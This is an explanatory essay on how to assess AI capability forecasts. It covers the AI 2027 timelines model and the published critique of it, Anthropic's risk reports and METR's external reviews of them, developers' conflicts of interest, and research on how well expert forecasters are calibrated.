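Readers can check much more when a forecaster publishes a working model. The best-known example accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at the leading AI company in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent within months. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) published the model behind the March 2027 date, along with its code, in *Timelines Forecast*.

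They forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of their two methods extends METR's measurements of the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. These were the main inputs:

| Input | Central estimate | Main basis |
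| --- | --- | --- |
| Time horizon in early 2025, at 80% success | 15 minutes | METR's measurements |
| Time horizon that a superhuman coder needs | Lifland: 10 years; Jurkovic: 1.5 months | judgement |
| Time for the horizon to double | 4.5 months | METR's trends, weighed by judgement |
| Chance that each doubling is quicker than the last | Lifland: 45%; Jurkovic: 40% | mostly theoretical argument |
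| Speed-up of research on AI algorithms once a superhuman coder exists | Lifland: 8.5 times; Jurkovic: 5.5 times | judgement |

Most of these came with wide ranges. Lifland's 80% range for the required horizon ran from one month to 1,200 years.

The core of the method is simple enough to do by hand. Ten years of work is 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times 15 minutes, which takes about 16.3 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, that is 73 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the total is

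$$4.5 \times \frac{1 - 0.9^{16.3}}{1 - 0.9} \approx 37 \text{ months.}$$

The same sums for Jurkovic's lower requirement give a striking comparison:

| Required horizon | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% quicker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland required a horizon about 80 times as long as Jurkovic did, but on the accelerating curve this adds only eight months to the forecast. The shape of the curve therefore matters more than the required horizon, which the two forecasters disagreed about most.

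The model then moves these dates earlier, on the assumption that AI will speed up AI research. With Lifland's central estimates, the dates become September 2028 for steady doublings and January 2027 for accelerating ones, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Without the speed-up, the date for steady doublings would be in 2031.

The second method, which Lifland trusted more, starts from the date when AI masters RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. It then adds time for each remaining gap between those tasks and real work, such as coping without automatic feedback. Lifland's median dates were 2027 from the first method and 2028 from the second. His overall forecast was 2030, because he suspected the models left out sources of delay.

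### What a critic found in the model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, after going through the equations and the code. Titotal first criticized the accelerating curve. The formula above can never exceed 45 months, however many doublings it includes, so the curve always reaches an infinite time horizon within that time. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still gave a median date of 2035.

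AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025. It argued that the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. It also defended the infinite horizon, arguing that if an AI can do every task human experts can, however long the task takes them, its time horizon has no upper limit.

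These are fair answers, but they don't justify the figure of 10%, about which the original model included no uncertainty. With Lifland's other estimates, 10% gives 37 months, while 5% would give 51 and 15% would give 28. Changing a number with little evidence behind it could therefore move the date by almost two years.

titotal also ran the model backwards, which turned up an outright mistake. If a model describes how AI speeds up research, it should give sensible values for past years too. This one implied that in 2022 AI had made research on algorithms slower than it would have been with no AI at all. The authors traced this to a bug. They had meant the model to assume that, halfway to a superhuman coder, AI would make this research 1.87 times as fast. The code used 3.06. Fixing the bug moved the median date back by nine months.

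Some of the model's data had little influence on its results. The authors had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores to predict when AI would master the benchmark, but the simulation used each forecaster's own range of dates instead. titotal at first called the description of this step a falsehood, then withdrew the accusation because a table in the write-up listed the ranges. The authors agreed that they should have been clearer.

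They also admitted that a widely shared graph of their prediction had not come from the model. Two members of the group had compared new AI systems with that graph and presented the match as modest support for their forecast. The graph rose faster in 2025 than the model's typical path did, so the group argues that the mistake understated its case. Even so, anyone who took the comparison for a test of the model was mistaken, because the model had not produced that curve.

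The most general criticism in the piece would apply even if the forecast contained no errors. titotal drew six curves, each of which arguably fits METR's data if one accepts a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the points. The curves predict a superhuman coder in anywhere from less than a year to about ten years, or never. The AI Futures Project liked this section of the piece and said it would have fit on its own blog.

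### What the authors changed

The group paid $500 each to titotal and to another critic, Peter Johnson. Johnson prompted the largest single correction, which Lifland made in May 2025. The original model had not properly allowed for diminishing returns, where each further improvement in AI takes more research effort than the last. Correcting this moved the first method's median by 13 months, more than fixing the bug did.

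With Lifland's estimates, all the corrections together moved that median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. AI Futures Project therefore maintained that the critics had not overturned its main claim that 2027 was a serious possibility. That seems right, but the forecast was not precise enough to support a particular year if fixing mistakes could move its median by more than two years. In December 2025 the group replaced the model with one that gives later dates.

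Commentators differed on how much the faults mattered. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the critique but thought that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. The bug gives some reason for caution about such matches. The steady curve fitted METR's oldest data fairly well only because of the bug, and fitted them worse once the authors fixed it.

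Publishing the code let a stranger working in spare time find an error that had shifted the forecast by nine months. If a company publishes only a date, outsiders can't check its calculation for such errors. But publishing graphs and simulations can also make guesses look like measurements. The authors have since added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Lifland had hesitated to add one because he feared that some readers would then dismiss a forecast he considered informative.

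### Reasons written after the number

Forecasters sometimes choose a number first and then look for reasons. Muehlhauser describes doing this in a report on which animals are conscious. He arrived at his probabilities by intuition, then thought about what might have influenced them, and then filled in a table of factors. His disclosure matters because readers might otherwise have assumed he calculated the probabilities from the table.

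Forecasters can also tune a model with many adjustable inputs to fit what they already believe. In the discussion below titotal's article, Lifland wrote that he had tried not to do this but "probably implicitly did to some extent". He agreed that the number of free inputs was a reason to distrust the forecast. Another commenter suggested treating the model as a check that the forecasters' views did not contradict known trends, not as the source of those views. On that reading, the model shows that a superhuman coder in 2027 is consistent with the data, which is a much weaker claim than that the data point to 2027.

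One way to check whether the published reasons support a forecast is to see whether the forecast changes when the author corrects a serious error in them. If it doesn't, the error probably wasn't in the reasoning that produced the forecast. Lifland passes this test at least in part. His median date for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, and AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the corrections as one of the causes.

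### Why detailed scenarios seem too likely

A story with many plausible steps can be more convincing than a bare prediction, although each added step makes the whole story less likely to come true. Tversky and Kahneman reported an example in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). At a forecasting conference in 1982, they asked one group of professionals to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the coming year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave a higher probability on average, although its event could not happen without the first group's event.

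The probability of a whole scenario is the probability of its first step, times the probability of the second step if the first has happened, and so on:

| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | 3 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 60% |

Suppose a developer predicts that by 2029 it will raise the money, finish its data centre on time, complete a training run, fix the model's reliability, win regulators' approval and then automate most office work. If each step has an 80% chance, the whole sequence has a 26% chance. For the sequence to have an 80% chance, each step would need to be more than 96% likely.

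This arithmetic is easy to misuse against a forecast. Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have succeeded, because the steps may depend on one another. For example, a company that has finished its data centre is more likely to complete its training run. The final event may also happen in some other way. If the developer's story has a 26% chance and other routes to automated office work add another 30%, the event has a 56% chance. The month-by-month story in *AI 2027* was very unlikely to come true in every detail, but that doesn't make a superhuman coder in 2027 unlikely.

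Adding up the median time for each gap between milestones can also underestimate the total. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that AI would need three more months to go from handling small sets of files to handling large, complex codebases, with an 80% range from half a month to 18 months. Three months is the median, but the average is about eight months because a delay can be much longer than any time saved. Lifland's medians for all seven gaps add up to 42.5 months, and the true median of the total is longer. The model avoids this error by drawing a random duration for each gap, adding them up and repeating this many times. A developer's plan that gives one typical date per milestone makes no allowance for long delays, so it will probably run late.

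### Sound reasoning from false inputs

A forecaster can reason well and still be off by years because of a wrong input. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which inspired much of the AI 2027 model, originally gave a median of about 2040 for AI that would transform the economy. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed. AI Futures Project reports that correcting the key inputs without changing the model's structure brings the median forward to about 2030.

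The group also cites a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who estimated that running transformative AI would take 8 to 10 orders of magnitude more computation than running GPT-4 (100 million to 10 billion times as much). Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought this estimate was far too high. The two could argue about it productively because Sanders had published it.

A reader who can't check every input should start with the one that matters most. The reader can find it by moving each input in turn to the other end of its plausible range and seeing how far the forecast date moves. In Larkfield's forecast, the doubling time matters most, so an hour studying the attached data would be more useful than an hour studying the interviews with engineers. If a company gives no ranges, the reader can still ask which single fact, if false, would most weaken the forecast.

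### Judgement that is hard to put into words

Some people object that these checks favour those who write well over those who judge well. Experienced doctors and chess players often see the right answer before they can explain it, and some forecasters may have a similar skill. Two results give the objection some support. One is from the tournament in which people forecast better when they were accountable for accuracy than when they were accountable for reasoning. The other is from a small competition reported in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, where one person had the top accuracy score from May to September and another won the prize for September's best explanation.

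Kokotajlo makes a version of this argument. In December 2025 he noticed that the group's new model gave later dates than his intuition did. He mostly followed the model but gave his intuition some weight because it had served him well. For example, he said his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* was "basically entirely intuition-based".

The argument works for people who have a record. Doctors and chess players learn quickly whether they were right, and others can count their successes. A one-off forecaster asks for the same trust without such a record. A forecast without reasons may still be right, but readers have no grounds to give it more weight than the forecaster's general reputation deserves. Muehlhauser allows authors to say that their reasons "cannot be easily summarized" and come from wide reading and many conversations, which at least keeps readers from mistaking a practised guess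 for a calculation.

Authors also leave out reasons they know but can't share. Kokotajlo mentioned private information that pushed him towards somewhat earlier dates, but his readers couldn't assess it. This happens much more often with AI developers, because the best evidence about their next model is usually inside the company.

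## Checking evidence held inside the company

Outsiders can't check evidence that a company keeps private, however clearly the company explains its reasoning. In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could take over the work of AI researchers. AI that does AI research could speed up progress in every other ability, including the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first in a series on catastrophic risks, rated the risk from automated research as "very low". METR then reviewed the argument with access to some of the private material behind it, so readers can compare the company's account of its evidence with an outsider's.

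### The survey of sixteen staff

Anthropic had tests for this ability, but most had become too easy for Opus 4.6. On one private set of machine-learning tasks, the model scored at or near the maximum on most of them. Another set consisted of small versions of real research projects. Its designer had judged that a model scoring below 0.6 could not match an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, so the test could no longer rule out that it matched one, though the score didn't prove that it did.

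Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model carry out long tasks). This was a forecast, since the staff had to predict what the model could do after three more months of engineering. Some of their experience was with earlier versions of the model.

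Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. They said it couldn't manage itself through a vague, week-long task and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Their estimates of how much more productive it made them ranged from 30% to 700%. Some of that spread may reflect different jobs, but it also suggests that staff find it hard to judge how much a model helps them.

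The reasoning is sensible, since a model that can't replace one junior researcher can't do the much harder job of automating a whole company's research. But the argument depends on the survey showing that the model can't replace a junior researcher.

### What METR found

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* gives details that Anthropic hadn't published about the survey. The lowest available answer to the main question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 0.1% had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 45%.

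Five of the 16 people didn't tick that box at first. Anthropic contacted them and later explained that these participants had been judging an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question as intended. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. METR thought it would have been more accurate to say that one participant gave no direct answer and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups.

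Anthropic asked people whether they had misread the question, which is reasonable, but it asked only those whose answers implied more risk. Some of the other eleven could have misread it too. People may also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct message than on a form. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

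The wording may also have invited low answers. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" a higher risk category for the model. The table with the main question covered abilities of a junior researcher "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the wording and the small sample minor problems. It was more worried about whether staff can judge such things at all, because of its experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower.

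METR also found two gaps in the reasoning that a perfect survey would have left open:

- AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it. If AI wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction, progress might still become dangerously fast.
- Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons development, on the assumption that AI would automate AI research first. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it.

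METR wrote two versions of its review and recommends that readers use the original, which covers the risk report as Anthropic first published it. The original lists the miscounted answer as a significant problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence. The updated version leaves out this problem because METR expected Anthropic to correct it. It also leaves out a smaller complaint, that Anthropic omitted the word "modest" when describing the survey question, which was about "modest" improvements to the scaffolding. The omission made the result sound slightly stronger than it was.

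METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it and said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only that evidence. It was persuaded by its own tests of the model and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field of research. METR finished on 27 April, when most of the survey's three months had passed, so it was judging the forecast partly by events that nobody could have known about in February.

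### What fifteen answers of "below 50%" can rule out

The survey would have produced fifteen answers of "below 50%" whether all fifteen people privately put the chance at 1% or at 45%, so the result doesn't help a reader tell which estimate they held.

The fifteen staff were all judging the same event, so if each of them gives it a 45% chance, the group as a whole also gives it 45%. Their answers shouldn't be multiplied together. Multiplying 50% by itself fifteen times, which gives about 1 in 33,000, would be correct for fifteen independent events that all had to happen.

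"Unlikely" is also a weak standard for a company that has to make the same judgement about each new model. Here is what it would allow over four models, if each had the same chance of being able to replace a junior researcher and the chances were independent:

| What all fifteen people believe about each model | What the survey records | Chance that at least one of four models could do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
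| 1% | "below 50%" | 4% |
| 20% | "below 50%" | 59% |
| 45% | "below 50%" | 91% |

So the survey can't support a rating of "very low" on its own. METR suggested adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people write in any percentage. It also wanted a larger sample, neutral wording, and a description of how much each person had used the model.

The fifteen answers are some evidence of opinion inside the company. If they came from a random sample of technical staff, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 18% of the staff thought the replacement more likely than not. If the share were 18%, there would be only a 5% chance that none of the fifteen would hold that view. This would rule out the possibility that most researchers expected the model to replace their junior colleagues and the company kept quiet about it.

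Even this depends on accepting the follow-ups. In the first round of answers, 5 of 16 people declined to call the replacement unlikely, which is compatible with anywhere from 11% to 59% of the staff doing the same. The sample also wasn't random, because Anthropic deliberately included people from different kinds of jobs. We can't tell from any of these figures whether the staff were right.

### What Anthropic asks of its reviewers

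METR's review was a trial run for a practice that Anthropic has since described in some detail. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, an external reviewer receives a private copy of a risk report with almost nothing removed, and has about 30 days to comment in public. The reviewer addresses these questions:

- Does the report contain enough information to assess the risks?
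- How strong are its reasoning and analysis?
- Which of its main claims does the reviewer disagree with, and why?
- How could the company reduce the risks further?
- Are the redactions in the public copy justified, and do any of them bear on the reviewer's disagreements?

The last question is especially useful to someone who can read only the public copy. A reviewer who can't reveal what a blacked-out passage contains can still say whether it would change a reader's mind.

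Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they should not depend entirely on companies like it for their income. They must not disclose confidential information, but the policy allows them to publish anything else, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

The policy requires such a review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, and the public copy is so heavily redacted that readers couldn't meaningfully assess the conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. If it wrongly concludes that none has, the requirement never applies, even though a reviewer would be most useful for catching that mistake. There is some protection, because at least 200 employees see the full report and can object, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can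 ask for a review at any time. Anthropic can also commission a review voluntarily, as it did with METR.

Anthropic had more control over METR's review of the February report than the policy describes. It could redact sensitive material and also veto publication, though it did neither. If a company vetoes critical reviews, the published ones will be more favorable than average, which can mislead readers. In this case, METR was free to say publicly throughout the review that it was taking place, so people would have noticed if nothing had been published. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

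Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed a different part of the August report for METR, using only Anthropic's internal copy. Anthropic could again have vetoed or redacted the review, and again did neither. The reviewers expect different terms in future.

### The August report

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers models that it had on 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the company still considered the most serious risks low, but higher than before. Anthropic wrote of Model 2 that "we are less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports", because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

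Anthropic had also changed the question. In February it had asked whether a model could replace one entry-level researcher. Its July policy sets a much higher bar: either a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI capabilities are advancing at twice their earlier rate and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the new evidence on the first point. Anthropic used a new test called CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that the company's staff had already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thought that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. These numbers are more informative than a row of ticks beside "below 50%", because readers can track the score from one report to the next.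 But the 85% figure is a judgement, and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, lower than its predecessor Mythos Preview, which scored 54.8%. The test may therefore be only a rough guide to how close models are to replacing research staff.

Mowshowitz also reports that substantial numbers of engineers now thought a model might fully replace junior employees within several months. In February, Anthropic had reported a unanimous no to a similar question. Someone who compared only the February and August conclusions, both of which were that the risk was low, would miss how far opinion inside the company had moved.

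On the second point, Anthropic thought that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. Nobody outside the company could check this from the public report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not asked for a review, but METR did one anyway, with much more access than in the spring. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low. But METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic regards as an early warning.

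METR did this review as part of a wider investigation of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports the investigation's main estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold is a doubling, which is well inside that range, so the same data can support the conclusion that it had been reached or that it hadn't.

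### Allowing for the company's interests

Around the same time, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It told investors in its filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, as Ajeya Cotra points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra concluded from the published findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had no part in the investigation and didn't see the confidential material.

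Anthropic told safety experts in August that it was below the threshold and told investors in the autumn that it was nearly there. The two statements are compatible, because the filing came months after the July cut-off and progress was fast. Investors also might not welcome the news, since crossing the threshold could bring new restrictions and costs, which weakens the suspicion that Anthropic tailored each statement to its audience. It is often unclear whether a company's interests favour overstating or understating a given claim. A developer may gain by exaggerating its progress to investors and by playing down the danger to regulators, and sometimes both claims are about the same ability.

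A reader can deal with this by asking how likely the company would have been to make the statement if it were false. Say that an outsider gives some ability a 30% chance of arriving next year, and then the developer announces that it will. The probabilities in this table are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on motive:

| Who makes the statement | Chance of making it if true | Chance of making it if false | Outsider's new estimate |
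| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A developer with inside knowledge and nothing to gain | 90% | 20% | 66% |
| A developer that is raising money | 90% | 70% | 36% |
| A developer for which the statement is costly | 40% | 4% | 81% |

The fund-raiser's announcement barely changes the estimate, even though the fund-raiser knows as much as the disinterested developer. Its knowledge is of little use to others if it would probably have made the same announcement whatever it knew. An admission against a company's interests deserves much more weight. When Anthropic wrote that its tests no longer captured its models' improvements, it weakened its own case that the risk was low, so the admission is easier to believe than the risk rating.

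Research on share recommendations has measured how much a conflict of interest can distort expert judgement. When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank usually handles the sale, and the bank's own analysts often then recommend the shares. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) compared these "buy" recommendations with those from analysts at other firms. Over the following year, the shares recommended by the banks' own analysts did about 18 percentage points worse than those recommended by the other analysts. Share prices also rose less when the banks' own analysts made a recommendation, so investors discounted their advice, but not by enough.

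The banks had worked closely with these companies and presumably knew more about them than rival banks did, yet their advice was worse. Their optimism may have been partly sincere, since a bank that chooses to sell a company's shares probably already thinks well of it. AI developers may be sincerely biased in the same way. The study gives us reason to expect a large bias, but the 18 points of share returns can't be converted into a correction for an AI forecast. A record of the developer's own past forecasts would be a better guide to the size of the bias.

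A developer can also affect the outcome in ways a stock analyst can't. If it has forecast that a dangerous ability is more than a year away, it can make the forecast true by delaying the training run that would produce the ability, or make it only look true to outsiders by keeping the finished model to itself. Anthropic disclosed Model 2 even though it had no plans to release it. If it had kept quiet, an outsider judging its progress by its public models could not have known that a stronger one existed.

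### Giving credit for inside knowledge

Outsiders should not ignore what developers say, because staff see unreleased models and failed experiments and use the newest tools every day. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by Anthropic, found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then.

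Inside knowledge is one explanation for the gap. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company, and those who work there have reasons to hope it succeeds. Many of them program for a living, and AI is unusually good at programming. A survey of opinions can't separate these causes. Asking staff to forecast short-term events that outsiders can check, such as next quarter's results on a public test, would help show whether they predict better than well-informed people elsewhere.

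The survey suggests one correction to the February case. Eleven staff called a replacement unlikely before anyone followed up, and the slanted wording may have been the reason. Their optimism probably wasn't, because staff who expect such fast progress would, if anything, tend to overrate a new model.

When a company won't publish its evidence, the best available substitute is usually an outsider who has seen it and can describe how much the public account leaves out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers speed up, which is plausible, but readers can't check it. METR responded by publishing a table showing which important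 evidence it could and could not discuss.

Readers of that assessment mostly have to trust METR's judgement, much as readers of the February report had to trust Anthropic's. METR has less to gain than Anthropic from a particular answer, although it needs companies to keep giving it access. METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that even the researchers who had seen it, at both organisations, were unsure how to put it together. A developer that sounds certain about its next model because of results it can't share may be claiming more than those results support.

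## What studies of expert forecasters show

A developer that has used its unreleased models knows more about them than its readers do, but people who know a subject well often overstate how well they can predict it. Researchers have measured this by scoring thousands of forecasts in politics, intelligence and medicine. When a developer has no forecasting record, readers can use those results to decide how far to adjust the probability it gives, and in which direction.

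### Political experts and tournament forecasters

The best-known study is *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Over two decades he collected 82,361 predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, according to the blog post *the dismal performance* (2010). He gave them three possible outcomes for each event and asked them to rate the likelihood of each from 0 to 10. One example in Jason Collins' notes on the book, *Expert Political judgment*, is whether a government will lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election.

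The experts were overconfident. They struggled to predict events in their own fields better than people from other fields did, and on some subjects they had trouble beating a rule that extrapolated base rates. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, reject a common reading of the book, that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

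Tetlock later helped to run the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament that IARPA held from 2011 to 2015. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 of the project's forecasts, made by 2,860 people on 344 questions. On average the forecasters were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely and were right 63.3% of the time, which is close to the calibration of weather forecasters. They were less well calibrated when they were very confident. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time, and those made with complete certainty came true 84% of the time.

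To explain why volunteers did so much better than Tetlock's experts, Moore and colleagues point out that the experts had no reward for accuracy, no training in probability, little practice and no prompt feedback. All the volunteers had practice, prompt feedback and scores that rewarded accuracy, and some, chosen at random, also had probability training. Their questions stayed open for 114 days on average, and a public ranking showed them how they were doing. Among people working alone, one hour of training cut overconfidence from 4.3 percentage points to 2.0 over the following year. A developer forecasting what AI will do in three years gets no such feedback in time to learn from it, so in this respect it is more like Tetlock's experts.

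### Intelligence analysts and officials

Some professionals make the opposite mistake. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts put probabilities in the internal versions of their reports, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

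The analysts' forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. They accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's study. The analysts wrote their own questions, so some may have been easy. But they were underconfident, meaning that events they called likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found the same pattern in a further 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words.

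*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), by Jeffrey Friedman of Dartmouth College, analyses 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. One question was whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Most questions were about current facts, but the officials were just as overconfident about future events.

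Both groups worked in national security, so the difference probably comes from how they made their judgements. Friedman's officials answered 30 to 40 questions in a quick survey. The Canadian analysts discussed their forecasts with colleagues, had a manager review them, and knew they would have to defend them to sceptical readers, which Mandel and Barnes think made them cautious. An executive's answer in an interview is more like a survey answer. A company forecast that several teams have reviewed is more like the Canadian reports, although the company, unlike the analysts, has something to sell.

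### Forecasts about one's own project

Doctors who lead clinical trials are perhaps the closest parallel to AI developers, because they forecast projects that they run themselves and want to succeed. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* compared their forecasts with the results:

| Event | Average forecast | How often it happened |
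| --- | --- | --- |
| The trial's main result is statistically significant | 59.6% | 43.3% |
| The trial recruits enough patients | 78.8% | 42.7% |
| The trial closes on time | 72.2% | 13.4% |

The investigators were too optimistic about all three, and by far the most about timing. They would have scored better on recruitment and timing if they had forecast 50% for every trial.

The forecasters had some ability to tell which trials would succeed. When one trial reached its main result and another didn't, the successful trial had the higher forecast about 77% of the time. So a developer may be fairly good at predicting which of its projects will work, even if it predicts the timing poorly.

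Developers often give a range of dates instead of a probability. A 90% range should contain the answer 90% of the time, so researchers can check ranges in much the same way as probabilities. Experts tend to make their ranges too narrow. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic* describes an April 2020 survey in which 140 British experts predicted four quantities, such as the number of deaths by the end of the year. For each quantity, they gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. On average, only 1.8 of the four ranges did, or 45%.

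If forecasting errors follow a bell curve, ranges that contain the truth 45% of the time need to be about 1.9 times as wide to contain it 75% of the time. That figure is not a general rule, because all four questions were about one pandemic, and the experts mostly underestimated it.

 A range of dates also has to stretch mostly towards later years, because its early end can't move into the past.

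### Other subjects and longer periods

Most of these forecasts covered months or a few years, while developers often look further ahead. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and found little he could learn from. Many old forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which could fit several decades, depending on how many users count as "wide." Few forecasters had stated probabilities, and there was usually no simple rule to compare their forecasts with.

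In the Good Judgment Project's tournament, ordinary forecasters were no better than chance about a year before a question closed, according to Muehlhauser's notes to the review. Superforecasters were much better than chance that early, and about as accurate as they were four months before closing. Their skill might therefore fade slowly over longer periods, but the tournament's questions didn't run long enough to tell.

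Tetlock and colleagues have since scored some forecasts that ran for up to 25 years. In 1988 and 1997 they had asked small groups, of 13 and 34 people, which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. The 1997 group also predicted which countries' borders would change. The table gives average Brier scores over 5, 10 and 25 years, where lower is better:

| Subject | Specialists | Others |
| --- | --- | --- |
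| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Changes to borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists were better than non-specialists at predicting nuclear powers, but not borders. Errors also grew with time two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear powers. With so few people, this is weak evidence that expertise can help with one long-range question and not with another that looks similar. The researchers also chose subjects that, unlike AI, change slowly.

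Open Philanthropy found that its staff's longer-range predictions about grants were about as accurate as their shorter-range ones. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports on 743 scored predictions, such as whether a charity would hire certain people by a given date. Prieto suspects that staff avoided long-range questions that seemed too hard, and AI developers can choose their questions in the same way. Staff also usually scored their own predictions.

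The expert forecasters were well calibrated overall, but of the eight events to which they gave more than a 90% chance, only slightly more than half happened. If about five happened, a calibrated forecaster would do that badly at most 4% of the time. This suggests that they were overconfident about these events, but the evidence is far from conclusive.

Overconfidence seems to carry over from one subject to another more reliably than skill does. Friedman found overconfidence in almost every set of questions he examined, and Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) reports that he has found similar biases in students and financial professionals.

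### How to correct a stated probability

A reader who thinks a forecaster is overconfident could simply subtract ten points, but that would turn a 5% forecast into a negative number. The usual method works with odds instead. A probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and the logarithm of those odds is called the log-odds. The reader multiplies the log-odds by a factor $a$ and converts the result back into a probability. If $p$ is the stated probability and $t$ the corrected one, then

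$$\ln\frac{t}{1-t} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

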